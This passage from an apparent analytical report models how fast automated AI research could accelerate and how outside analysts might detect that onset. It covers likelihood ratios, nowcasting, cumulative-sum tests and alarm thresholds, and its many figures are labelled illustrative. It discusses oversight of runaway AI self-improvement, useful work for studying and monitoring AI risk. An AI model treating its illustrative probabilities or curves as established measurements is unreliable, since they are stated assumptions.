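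The inputs to this calculation are weak, although the arithmetic is sound. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. If *r* were 0.8, with β and the first doubling unchanged, the pace would fall to about 60% of its starting value after 18 months. The estimates of *r* also use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. They measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run.

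The starting pace is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. If even a small part of that workforce were useful on the first day, progress would start well above today's pace. The 18-month figure does not include this jump.

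### What a five-month lag costs

With k·g0 at 0.6 a year, the pace reaches twice its starting value at month 10, four times at month 15 and ten times at month 18. Suppose a signal appears only once the pace has doubled, and the evidence then takes five months to reach an analyst. At month 15 she concludes that the pace has doubled, when it has already quadrupled. By then the company has made progress that would have taken about 2.3 years at the starting pace, half of it during the five-month lag.

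If she raises an alarm that day, she has three months before the pace reaches ten times. A government that needs three months to arrange an inspection would arrive just as the pace reached that level.

On this curve, the pace always takes as long to go from double to infinite as it took to double. It doubles at month 10 and becomes infinite at month 20. An infinite pace is impossible, so progress must leave the curve before then, but the curve still gives analysts a useful rule. A signal that first responds to a doubled pace has to arrive in less time than the pace took to double. In the central case, financial signals from a listed company would easily arrive in time, with a lag of two to five months. A change in the pace of releases might take 14 months to show, which could be too late.

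The slower loop uses an *r* of 1.2, the low end of the central estimates. With β unchanged, the pace rises tenfold after about 30 months instead of 18. In the faster loop, the tenfold rise takes nine months. This happens if *r* is 1.9, or if *r* keeps its original value but partial automation has already doubled the pace before AI does all the research. Doubling *g0* halves the time to reach each point on the curve.

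| | Slower loop | Central case | Faster loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·g0, per year | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Pace doubles | Month 17 | Month 10 | Month 5 |
| Pace reaches tenfold | Month 30 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| Analyst reads a signal with a five-month lag | Month 22 | Month 15 | Month 10 |
| Pace by then | 2.9 times | 4 times | Infinite on the curve |
| Progress by then, at the starting pace | 2.9 years | 2.3 years | No finite value |

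In the slower case, the analyst has about eight months before the pace of progress reaches tenfold. In the faster case, evidence that the pace has doubled arrives a month after it has reached tenfold, so no signal with a five-month lag would help. Nobody can say in advance which case applies, because all three are consistent with the published estimates of *r*.

### What could slow the loop

The last few months of the curve are the least believable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models like this one leave out the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord shows that the pace can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each round. He expects the generation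 time to reach a minimum, which would end the steepest part of the acceleration.

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. On the central curve, software quality has to rise about tenfold between months 15 and 18. A company that needed a three-month training run for each new model would have to get the whole increase from one model.

Companies may be able to get around this limit by improving a model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently to shorten the run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go. A minimum generation time also wouldn't make the loop harmless. In Ord's models, growth can still be faster than exponential when every round takes the same time, as long as the improvements grow quickly enough.

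Computing power is a bigger uncertainty, because researchers need it for experiments however many agents they have. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Labour substitutes well for compute in one of their two models, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if the second model is right, software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

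Even an answer in between could be enough to stop the acceleration. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, in a standard formula where those shares stay fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips then raises research effort by only 26%. The relevant value of *r* falls to a third of the published one, from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, which is too low to sustain the acceleration. Whether the curve applies may therefore depend more on this question than on the exact value of *r*.

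Tasks that AI can't do could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation can overcome such tasks if it advances quickly enough, but the model covers hardware research as well as software. They know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

A slow feedback loop isn't necessarily easier to spot. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the spread of improvements to an epidemic. His reproduction number is above 1 when a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain one development cycle later. Near that threshold, the extra growth is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. Cycle length also limits how fast the effect can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of a small improvement takes at least about ten months to double if a cycle lasts six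 months, and about five if it lasts three. Even staff at the company developing the AI might not notice the change for a while, and any delay in outside signals would add to that.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Chan and colleagues' curve starts at full automation, but a loop could sustain itself earlier. This is the case Cunningham and colleagues examine in their September 2026 paper, whose lead author works at METR. Their test multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1:

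1. How much software efficiency grows for each proportional increase in research effort. They use 1, because both have grown about threefold a year.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves. They use 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

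The second quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is where their threshold of 15% per index point comes from.

Their estimate that the real figure is about 9% comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have meant more than a ninefold gain.

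Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, its researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the gain for individual Anthropic researchers from coding agents is plausibly above twofold, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merge each day. A twofold gain would average about 4% a point over the 16 points, but recent growth could have been faster. If research productivity had doubled over just the last five points, growth would have reached 15% a point.

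A second way to estimate the same quantity gives a lower answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend efficiently, the quantity equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, agents would have to take up about half of all research spending for the quantity to reach the threshold. If they took up a tenth, it would be at most 3% per point. The range relies on a 2023 study, so the gap between the two methods reflects the data as much as the loop.

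Outsiders could look for the share of a lab's research compute used to run internal coding models. OpenAI reported in July that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't give the share itself. Publishing that percentage even once would make this test much more useful.

The paper also explains why an acceleration might stop. AI is probably better at improving some parts of model training than others, especially where it can check the results easily. Those improvements can have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company might therefore go through what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which would look like the start of the feedback loop in public data until the easy gains ran out. In a July note on the paper, Cunningham and colleagues said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

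Testing each company separately may also miss a loop that runs through several of them. Burtsev shows that an industry can be self-amplifying even if no single company is, because companies learn from one another's papers, tools and staff. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

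### Partial automation comes first

Companies won't go from no automation to full automation overnight, so outsiders may have years of earlier signs. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work, although it has not reached full self-improvement. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the August figure in September, so the lag can be just weeks when companies choose to disclose.

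It is unclear how long this stage will last. Kwa's simple model, published in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from a faster recent trend and suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If either date is right, a hiring signal that is a year late could still arrive before the loop starts and show how much work AI has taken over.

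Partial automation also makes a doubled pace harder to interpret. Based on METR's figures, an analyst who treated a doubling as proof of the loop would already have raised the alarm over Anthropic. She could wait for a fourfold pace instead, but the central curve doesn't reach that until month 15. With a five-month lag, she would see it at month 20, by which time the curve has ended.

She would do better to use slow signals, such as the mix of research jobs, to track how much of the work AI is doing, and fast signals to track the pace. If the slow signals suggest that a company is close to full automation, a small rise in the pace should worry her more than a doubling would have in 2025.

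## Combining the signals into one probability

A small rise in the pace of releases means more at a company that has automated most of its research than at one that has automated little. Analysts who combine several signals usually make such adjustments in their heads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, lets them write the adjustments down so that others can check them.

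*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, favours combining several imperfect signals over looking for one definitive metric. It also warns that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signals would get far less reliable results than companies that monitor it themselves. Combining the signals can't remove that disadvantage, but it shows how much each one contributes to the probability, so readers who disagree can see which number to change.

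### Fixing the states and signals first

Before looking at any data, the analyst writes down the company, the date, the three states and exactly what would count as seeing each signal. For example, "On 1 October the company's jobs page lists at least 20% fewer research roles than a year earlier" is much more precise than "research hiring slows". With the vaguer definition, she could go through the openings by team, country and seniority until she found a group in which they had fallen.

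She also has to write down what she would expect to see in each state. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The essay described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that its author could defend, and drew its indicators from the differences between them. They included wide use of AI agents, continued geometric growth in data-centre spending and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

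The essay gave dates, so readers can now check it. But some of its indicators, such as whether progress on reasoning is "real, sustained, and broadly applicable", are so loose that two readers could score them differently. The author also thought the most important question was probably how far AI was speeding up AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the frontier labs could see the answer.

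### From signals to a probability

The next step is to give each signal a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if a state holds than if it does not. Suppose 60% of self-accelerating companies would cut the share of compute that serves customers, as would 40% of other companies. Such a cut would have a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

The table shows a worked example for "self-accelerating" against the other two states. All the numbers are illustrative. The calculation starts from a base rate of 5%, the probability before the analyst considers any signals.

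| Signal | What the analyst sees | Probability if self-accelerating | Probability otherwise | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen | Running probability if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | New capacity above the company's past trend | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Serving capacity | Customers' share of compute falls | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 9% |
| Hiring | Fewer research openings than a year ago | 39% | 30% | 1.3 | 0.87 | 11% |
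| Publications | Papers credit AI with more of the work | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Finance | Compute costs grow faster than staff costs | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Releases | Several releases in a row above trend | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 0.46 | 26% |

To combine the ratios, the analyst multiplies them:

1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.3 × 2.0 = 6.7

She can't multiply a probability by this number, so she first converts the 5% base rate to odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 6.7 gives odds of 0.35, which is a probability of about 26% (0.35 / 1.35).

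Signals that the analyst looks for and doesn't find also change the probability. In the example, if releases were above trend but the analyst looked for the other five signals and saw none of them, the probability would be 3%, below the base rate. Releases alone would have raised it to nearly 10%. *Fighting Fire with Fire (2026)*, a paper on catching students who copy answers from an AI assistant, uses the same arithmetic. Its detector adds the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying them, and includes the questions where a student's answer doesn't match the assistant's.

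When a signal can't be observed, for example because a company publishes no figures on its spending, the analyst should normally use a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. She might use a slightly higher ratio if she thinks a self-accelerating company would be more likely to stop publishing.

Signals that appear long after the loop starts should have likelihood ratios closer to 1. Suppose that if the loop is running, there is a 40% chance it started early enough to affect the latest releases. Otherwise, the releases would look the same as they would without the loop. The ratio for releases then drops from 2.0 to 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, and the final probability drops from 26% to 20%.

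The result also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same six signals, a base rate of 1% gives a probability of 6%, and a base rate of 20% gives 63%. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection (2026)*, a paper on detecting AI-written text, recommends stating the prior assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability together. An outside assessment of a company should do the same. The analyst has to check where her base rate comes from, because if she takes it from forecasters who have already seen the company's latest releases, she will count those releases twice.

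"Not self-accelerating" covers two states, tool use and steady automation. Suppose the base rates are 25% for tool use, 70% for steady automation and 5% for self-acceleration, and the chances that customers' share of compute falls in those states are 26%, 45% and 60%. The weighted average for the first two states is 40%, which gives the ratio of 1.5 for self-acceleration. The ratio is 2.3 against tool use alone but only 1.3 against steady automation, so this signal is much better at distinguishing automation from tool use than self-acceleration from steady automation.

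As evidence of heavy automation builds up, the steady state becomes more likely than tool use, and the ratio of 1.5 falls towards 1.3. The analyst can avoid this problem by tracking all three states. For each signal, she multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Seeing customers' share fall changes the three probabilities from 25%, 70% and 5% to 16%, 77% and 7%.

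### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each state, which is unlikely here. A company that builds a large data centre will use more power, change how it divides its chips and report higher compute costs, so multiplying all three ratios counts the same construction project three times.

The simplest remedy is to group such signals and give the group one ratio. In the example, power, serving capacity and finance contribute a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or 2.3. If their combined ratio should be only 1.5, the product of all the ratios falls from 6.7 to 4.3, and the probability falls from 26% to about 18%.

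There is also a general limit on what correlated signals can add. Each signal has an error, meaning the part of its movement that has nothing to do with the state, such as customer growth. If *n* equally good signals have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent signals:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). If each signal's error has variance σ², the average of the *n* signals has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent signals would have error variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

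| Correlation between errors | Six signals are worth | Any number of signals is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a sixth signal adds very little. Five signals are worth 1.67 independent ones and six are worth 1.71, a gain of about 0.05. An independent signal with only a tenth of the precision would add 0.1, about twice as much. An analyst with time to add one more source should therefore look for one that customer growth does not affect, even if it is weak.

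The limit also applies to the likelihood ratios. For equally good signals with normally distributed errors, the logarithm of the combined ratio is the sum of the signals' individual log ratios divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is 3.5 here. If the six signals in the example met those conditions, the combined ratio would fall from 6.7 to 1.7 and the probability from 26% to 8%. The grouped estimate of 18% is higher because it assumes that hiring, publications and releases are independent of the data-centre signals and of one another. The correct probability is likely between 8% and 18%, because customer growth affects most of the signals to some extent.

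Signals can also provide more evidence together than separately. Faster releases are stronger evidence of automated research when computing power has grown at its old rate, and multiplying separate likelihood ratios for computing power and releases misses this. It would be better to choose the ratio for releases based on growth in computing power, for example 1.3 if computing power surged and 3 if it did not.

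### Nowcasting

Economists handle late and overlapping data more systematically, using a method called nowcasting. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines it as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. Central banks need it because the first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States or the United Kingdom comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, they have surveys, monthly production figures and other series that arrive at different times and cover different periods.

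A nowcasting model treats the thing of interest as a hidden state, and has two kinds of equation. One describes how the state changes over time, and the other links each series to the state. For AI research automation, a simple version might look like this:

s(t) = s(t − 1) + u(t)

x_i(t) = a_i + b_i × s(t − L_i) + e_i(t)

Here *s* is the hidden level of automation and *u* is its change from one period to the next. Each signal *x_i* has its own usual level *a_i*, sensitivity to automation *b_i* and response lag *L_i*, and *e_i* covers everything else that moves the signal. Another hidden factor, such as the size of a company's data-centre build-out, can be added to the equations for power, serving capacity and finance so that their shared movement isn't mistaken for automation.

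A procedure called the Kalman filter updates the model's estimate. The filter predicts each new figure before it arrives, then revises its estimate by the difference between the figure and the prediction (the "news") times a weight, which is larger for more reliable signals. Suppose the model puts a company's pace of progress at 1.0 times its old level, with a standard error of 0.2, and new releases suggest 1.6, with a standard error of 0.4. The weight is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.2, so the estimate rises by a fifth of the difference, to 1.12. If a figure is missing, the filter makes no revision and the uncertainty of its estimate grows. If a filing about June arrives in October, the filter revises the estimate for June and carries the change forward.

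*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a working model that combines 35 economic series, with data going back to 1985, into a weekly estimate of GDP growth. The model also produces uncertainty bands and a breakdown of how much each group of data moved the estimate. Every series depends on one global factor, and smaller groups, such as surveys and labour-market data, also share their own factors. The economists dropped capacity utilisation because it moved too closely with industrial production.

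The model's typical error on the day before the first official figure was about 1.1 percentage points in a reconstruction of what it would have estimated from 2006 to 2019. It did much worse in the pandemic. In early May 2020, after the April employment figures came out, the reconstructed estimate for that quarter fell to an annual rate of −143.1%, although an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. The model's 68% band had widened to only 6.5 points, which was far too narrow. By the end of the quarter the estimate had recovered to around −36%, against a first official figure of −32.9%.

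This is worrying for nowcasts of the feedback loop, because its onset would also be unlike anything in the data. The New York Fed's economists could repair their model afterwards because they could check its errors against official GDP figures. AI research automation has no official figure, and the nearest equivalents, occasional disclosures such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, are far too few to estimate the sensitivities and lags in the equations. For now, an analyst would have to set most of those numbers by judgement.

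Bańbura and colleagues report that the value of a series depends on how early it arrives as well as on how closely it tracks GDP. Surveys are especially useful early in a quarter, when little hard data is available. The same should apply here, so job advertisements could be useful between financial filings even though they are a weaker signal.

### Testing for a change in trend

A cumulative-sum test checks only whether a series has moved away from its expected trend. In each period, the analyst subtracts the trend value and an allowance for ordinary noise from the observed value. She adds the result to a running total, which she resets to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold. Several small deviations in the same direction can therefore trigger an alarm even if none would alone.

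Suppose an analyst measures a company's pace of progress each quarter as a multiple of its old pace, with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 1. On Chan and colleagues' central curve, in which the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 18 months, the readings without any noise would be:

| Months since full automation | Average pace | Excess over 1.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
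| 1–3 | 1.08 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7–9 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 10–12 | 2.12 | 0.87 | 1.28 |

The alarm comes at month 12, when the pace is already 2.5 times its starting value, or later if the data arrive late. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger the alarm at month 9 but cause more false alarms.

The test also can't distinguish the loop from a single jump in pace. If a new training method doubled the pace at once, the total would rise by 0.75 a quarter and the alarm would come after six months, sooner than for the loop. An analyst could restart the test after the first alarm, with the new pace as the trend. Only a loop would then set off a second alarm, but on the central curve that alarm would come at month 18, when the pace had already reached tenfold.

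A cumulative-sum test outputs a date, so it doesn't give a probability by itself. It is probably best used to define the release signal in the likelihood-ratio method. The analyst could simulate how often the test would raise an alarm in each state, then divide one rate by the other to get the likelihood ratio.

### Scoring rival explanations

People can also weigh the evidence without a formula, as long as they do it in a structured way. Intelligence analysts use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the possible explanations and mark whether each piece of evidence fits or counts against each one. They rank the explanation with the least evidence against it highest, which helps guard against collecting support for the explanation they favour.

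Here is how four observations about an imaginary company might be scored:

| Evidence | Feedback loop running | Heavy automation, steady pace | New training method, little automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several releases above trend | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Company limits customers' use | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fewer research openings | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Rival companies speed up at the same time | Against | No bearing | Fits |

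The limits on customers fit every explanation, so they don't help choose between them, however alarming they look. Each explanation has one piece of evidence against it, but some of this evidence is stronger. A faster pace rules out the steady state almost by definition, unless the measurements are wrong. Fewer research openings might have a mundane cause, such as a tight budget, and rivals might have sped up because they learned from the company, so the loop and the new training method both remain possible. The analyst could then check whether rivals published papers on a new method shortly before they sped up. If they did, that would favour the new training method.

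The method produces a ranking and a list of the evidence that matters most. It can handle evidence that has no history from which to estimate a ratio, such as a remark in an interview or a sudden resignation. Its weakness is that the marks are opinions, and using a panel of experts helps less than one might hope.

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. They all received the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula for correlated signals, 13 such forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures somewhat overstate how redundant the experts are, because experts who are right will also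 agree with one another.

In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlation between the pieces of information is central to how strongly experts agree. Ten people who read the same six signals about Anthropic would therefore tend to make the same mistakes. A panel would do better with members who have different sources, such as an energy analyst and a recruiter, and who submit their scores before talking to one another.

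### How a fitted model can fail

Even with plenty of past data, a model can go wrong when the people behind the data change their behaviour. A well-known case is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, which used online searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors with flu-like illness. Google tested the 50 million most common searches against official figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

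The model's estimates explained 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures in the years used to build it, but only 64% in live use. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%. The model also missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. It estimated 0.3 points of illness above the normal level over the wave, while official data showed 10.3.

Google then rebuilt the model with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. It fitted the past even better, at 94%, but badly overestimated the 2012/13 season. Its peak was 10.6% of doctor visits, against 6.1% in the official data, and it dated the start of the national epidemic eight weeks too early. Its weekly ups and downs still matched the official data closely that season, so an analyst who checked only the correlation would have thought the model was working.

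Olson and colleagues suggest that people had changed how they searched, and that the new epidemics differed from the old ones in timing, location and patients' ages. *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, adds that news coverage of flu prompted more searches. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

The companies that develop AI change their behaviour much faster than flu patients do. They reorganise research teams, switch from renting data centres to owning them, and adopt new rules about which models to release, so a likelihood ratio that was right in 2025 might be wrong by 2027. They might also change what they publish because they know outsiders are watching, which was hardly a concern with flu searches. Health officials could compare Google's estimates with official data one or two weeks later, but an analyst might not find out for years that the ratios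 for AI companies had stopped working.

### No confirmed case to learn from

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody has ever confirmed a case of onset. Without one, an analyst can't count how often self-accelerating companies cut their hiring or speed up their releases. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts for checking how accurate its methods are. On this view, the 26% in the example is guesswork, and publishing it would make the guesses behind it seem more reliable than they are.

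The objection is right about the top half of each ratio. But an analyst can estimate the bottom half, the probability of an observation when the loop is not running, from history, because as far as anyone knows the loop has never run. If releases were above trend in 3 of the past 16 quarters, she could put the probability at about 19%. If something had never happened in 16 quarters, she should still not use zero. A common rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of periods, which gives 1/18, or about 6%.

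Faster progress can also be a false signal. Reasoning models sped up progress without a feedback loop, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio for releases can't be tiny. But most of the historical evidence comes from companies in the tool-use state, so it is weak evidence about what a heavily automated company with a steady pace would look like.

The top half must come from another source, such as expert elicitation, which means asking experts for the numbers in a structured way. An analyst might ask, "Of 100 companies that had been self-accelerating for six months, how many would have fewer research openings than a year before?" She can test the experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many research jobs a company will list next month, and give more weight to the ones who do well.

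She should take the geometric mean of the experts' ratios, because multiplying them would treat each opinion as separate evidence. If five experts put the ratio for releases at 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the geometric mean is 2.1 and the product is 43. Elicitation makes the experts' guesses explicit, but they are still guesses about something none of them has seen.

Another reply is to publish ranges. In the grouped version of the example, which has four ratios and a probability of 18%, suppose each ratio could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the probability is roughly between 12% and 28%. If they all go in the same direction, it is between 7% and 39%. The second range is safer to publish, because a person who overrates one signal will probably overrate the others. Neither range includes uncertainty about the 5% base rate,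 which would widen both.

A range that wide is still informative, though a government official may want one number. All of its values are above the base rate but below 50%, so the signals make the loop more likely but don't show that it is running. An analyst can then see which ratio affects the result most and spend her time on that one.

The most promising reply is to estimate the ratios from partial automation, which has already happened. Outsiders can check what each signal did before, during and after the summer of 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI handed much more of their research to AI.

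Some evidence suggests that the example's ratio of 1.5 for the serving signal is too high. At OpenAI in 2025, the signal appears to have moved in the wrong direction. If that is typical, the ratio should be close to 1, and the naive probability in the example would fall from 26% to 19%.

Chan and colleagues argue in their paper on metrics that different measures can make up for one another's weaknesses. Fitting a model that combines the signals would show whether this holds for the measures outsiders can get. If companies published figures such as the capital share, along with the list of actions their AI systems may take without human approval, outsiders could check their signals against this information.

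Fitting to partial automation has two limits. Only a handful of companies have gone through it, and they aren't independent cases because they share customers, chip suppliers and training methods. Partial automation also concerns the boundary between tool use and heavy automation. Analysts could learn from it how hiring changes when agents take over engineering, but almost nothing about the ratio for releases, which contributes most to the probability of self-acceleration. That ratio will have to come from models of the loop and expert judgement until somebody confirms a first case.

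## False alarms, missed alarms and when to raise one

An analyst who has estimated the probability that a company is self-accelerating still has to decide whether it is high enough to raise an alarm. With a low threshold, most of her alarms will concern companies that are only growing fast, but with a high one she may miss the start of the feedback loop. Her detection rate is the share of reviews of self-accelerating companies that lead to an alarm, and her false-alarm rate is the share of reviews of other companies that do.

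### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a test has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Because self-acceleration is rare, most of its alarms would be false. With a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 reviews concern a self-accelerating company, and the test raises an alarm in 35 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 reviews, so 35 of the 130 alarms are correct, or 27%. With a base rate of 1%, there are 7 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 7% are correct.

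The test is better at reassuring people. With the 5% base rate, a review that raises no alarm lowers the probability to under 2%.

An analyst who reviews five companies every quarter would raise about two false alarms in her 20 reviews a year, with an 88% chance of at least one. For half her alarms to be correct, she would need a false-alarm rate of 3.7% at the higher base rate and 0.7% at the lower one. A rate of 0.7% means about one false alarm in 140 reviews, or one every seven years, so it would take many years to confirm that a test was that good.

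A second test could help much more. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it confirms about 25 of the 35 correct alarms but only about 10 of the 95 false ones, so 72% of the alarms raised by both tests are correct.

Outside signals rarely provide a nearly independent second test, because they are correlated. If a surge of new customers sets off the first alarm, it will probably set off the second too. Suppose the second test confirms 85% of the correct alarms and half of the false ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that the alarm is correct from 27% to only 39%. Repeating the first test next quarter has the same problem, because the new customers will still be there. A nearly independent test would probably need evidence from inside the company, such as the records METR used at Anthropic.

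### Choosing a threshold

The analyst can change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by changing the threshold, the score at which she raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, she catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. A useless test raises alarms equally often whether or not automated AI research is happening, so its curve follows the diagonal. A better test's curve bends further above the diagonal.

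The table shows five points on one such curve, which passes through the 70% and 10% used above. Scores are assumed to be normally distributed, with the same spread for self-accelerating companies as for others. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors in 100 reviews at a 5% base rate, counting each false alarm as 1.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms that are right | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
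|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 61% | 8 | 36 | 176 |
| 5% | 56% | 37% | 9 | 27 | 114 |
| 10% | 70% | 27% | 13 | 25 | 85 |
| 20% | 83% | 18% | 21 | 27 | 61 |
| 30% | 90% | 14% | 30 | 34 | 54 |

If missing the loop is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate has the lowest expected harm of the five. If it is only twice as bad, the analyst should use the strictest threshold, although she would miss 70% of real cases. If it is fifty times as bad, she should use the loosest, although 86% of her alarms would be false.

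The same reasoning gives a rule for acting on a probability. A response is worthwhile if the probability is above

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing)

Acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 33% if a miss is twice as bad as acting needlessly, 9% if it is ten times as bad and 2% if it is fifty times as bad. The 2% threshold is below the 5% base rate, so a response with that threshold is worth having in place all the time, without waiting for a signal.

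The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Sending a company a list of questions costs almost nothing, while stopping its research for three months could cost billions of dollars and give its rivals a lead. A 27% probability could therefore justify the questions but not the stoppage. People will also disagree about how bad each error is, because the company bears most of the harm from false alarms and everyone else shares the harm from a miss. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but to apply it, each side has to state how much worse it thinks a miss would be than a false alarm.

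### Warning systems for currency crises

Economists have more experience with this kind of warning system than anyone in AI. They have long tried to predict currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses much of its value or comes under heavy pressure to do so. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed what became known as the signals approach in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998).

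"Leading Indicators of Currency Crises" (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) describes a warning system that monitors several indicators, each with its own threshold. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a currency crisis might come within 24 months. The thresholds balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises. Exports and the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend were among the indicators with the best record.

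Economists rank such indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio. This is the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet months in which an indicator gives a signal) divided by the detection rate (the share of pre-crisis months in which it does), or one divided by the likelihood ratio of an alarm. A test with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 70% has a ratio of 0.14. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it gives a signal just as often in quiet months as before a crisis. Some of the indicators that economists tested had ratios of about 1.

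An analyst can't choose a threshold by this ratio alone. In the table above, the strictest threshold has the lowest ratio (0.03, compared with 0.33 at the loosest) but misses 70% of real cases.

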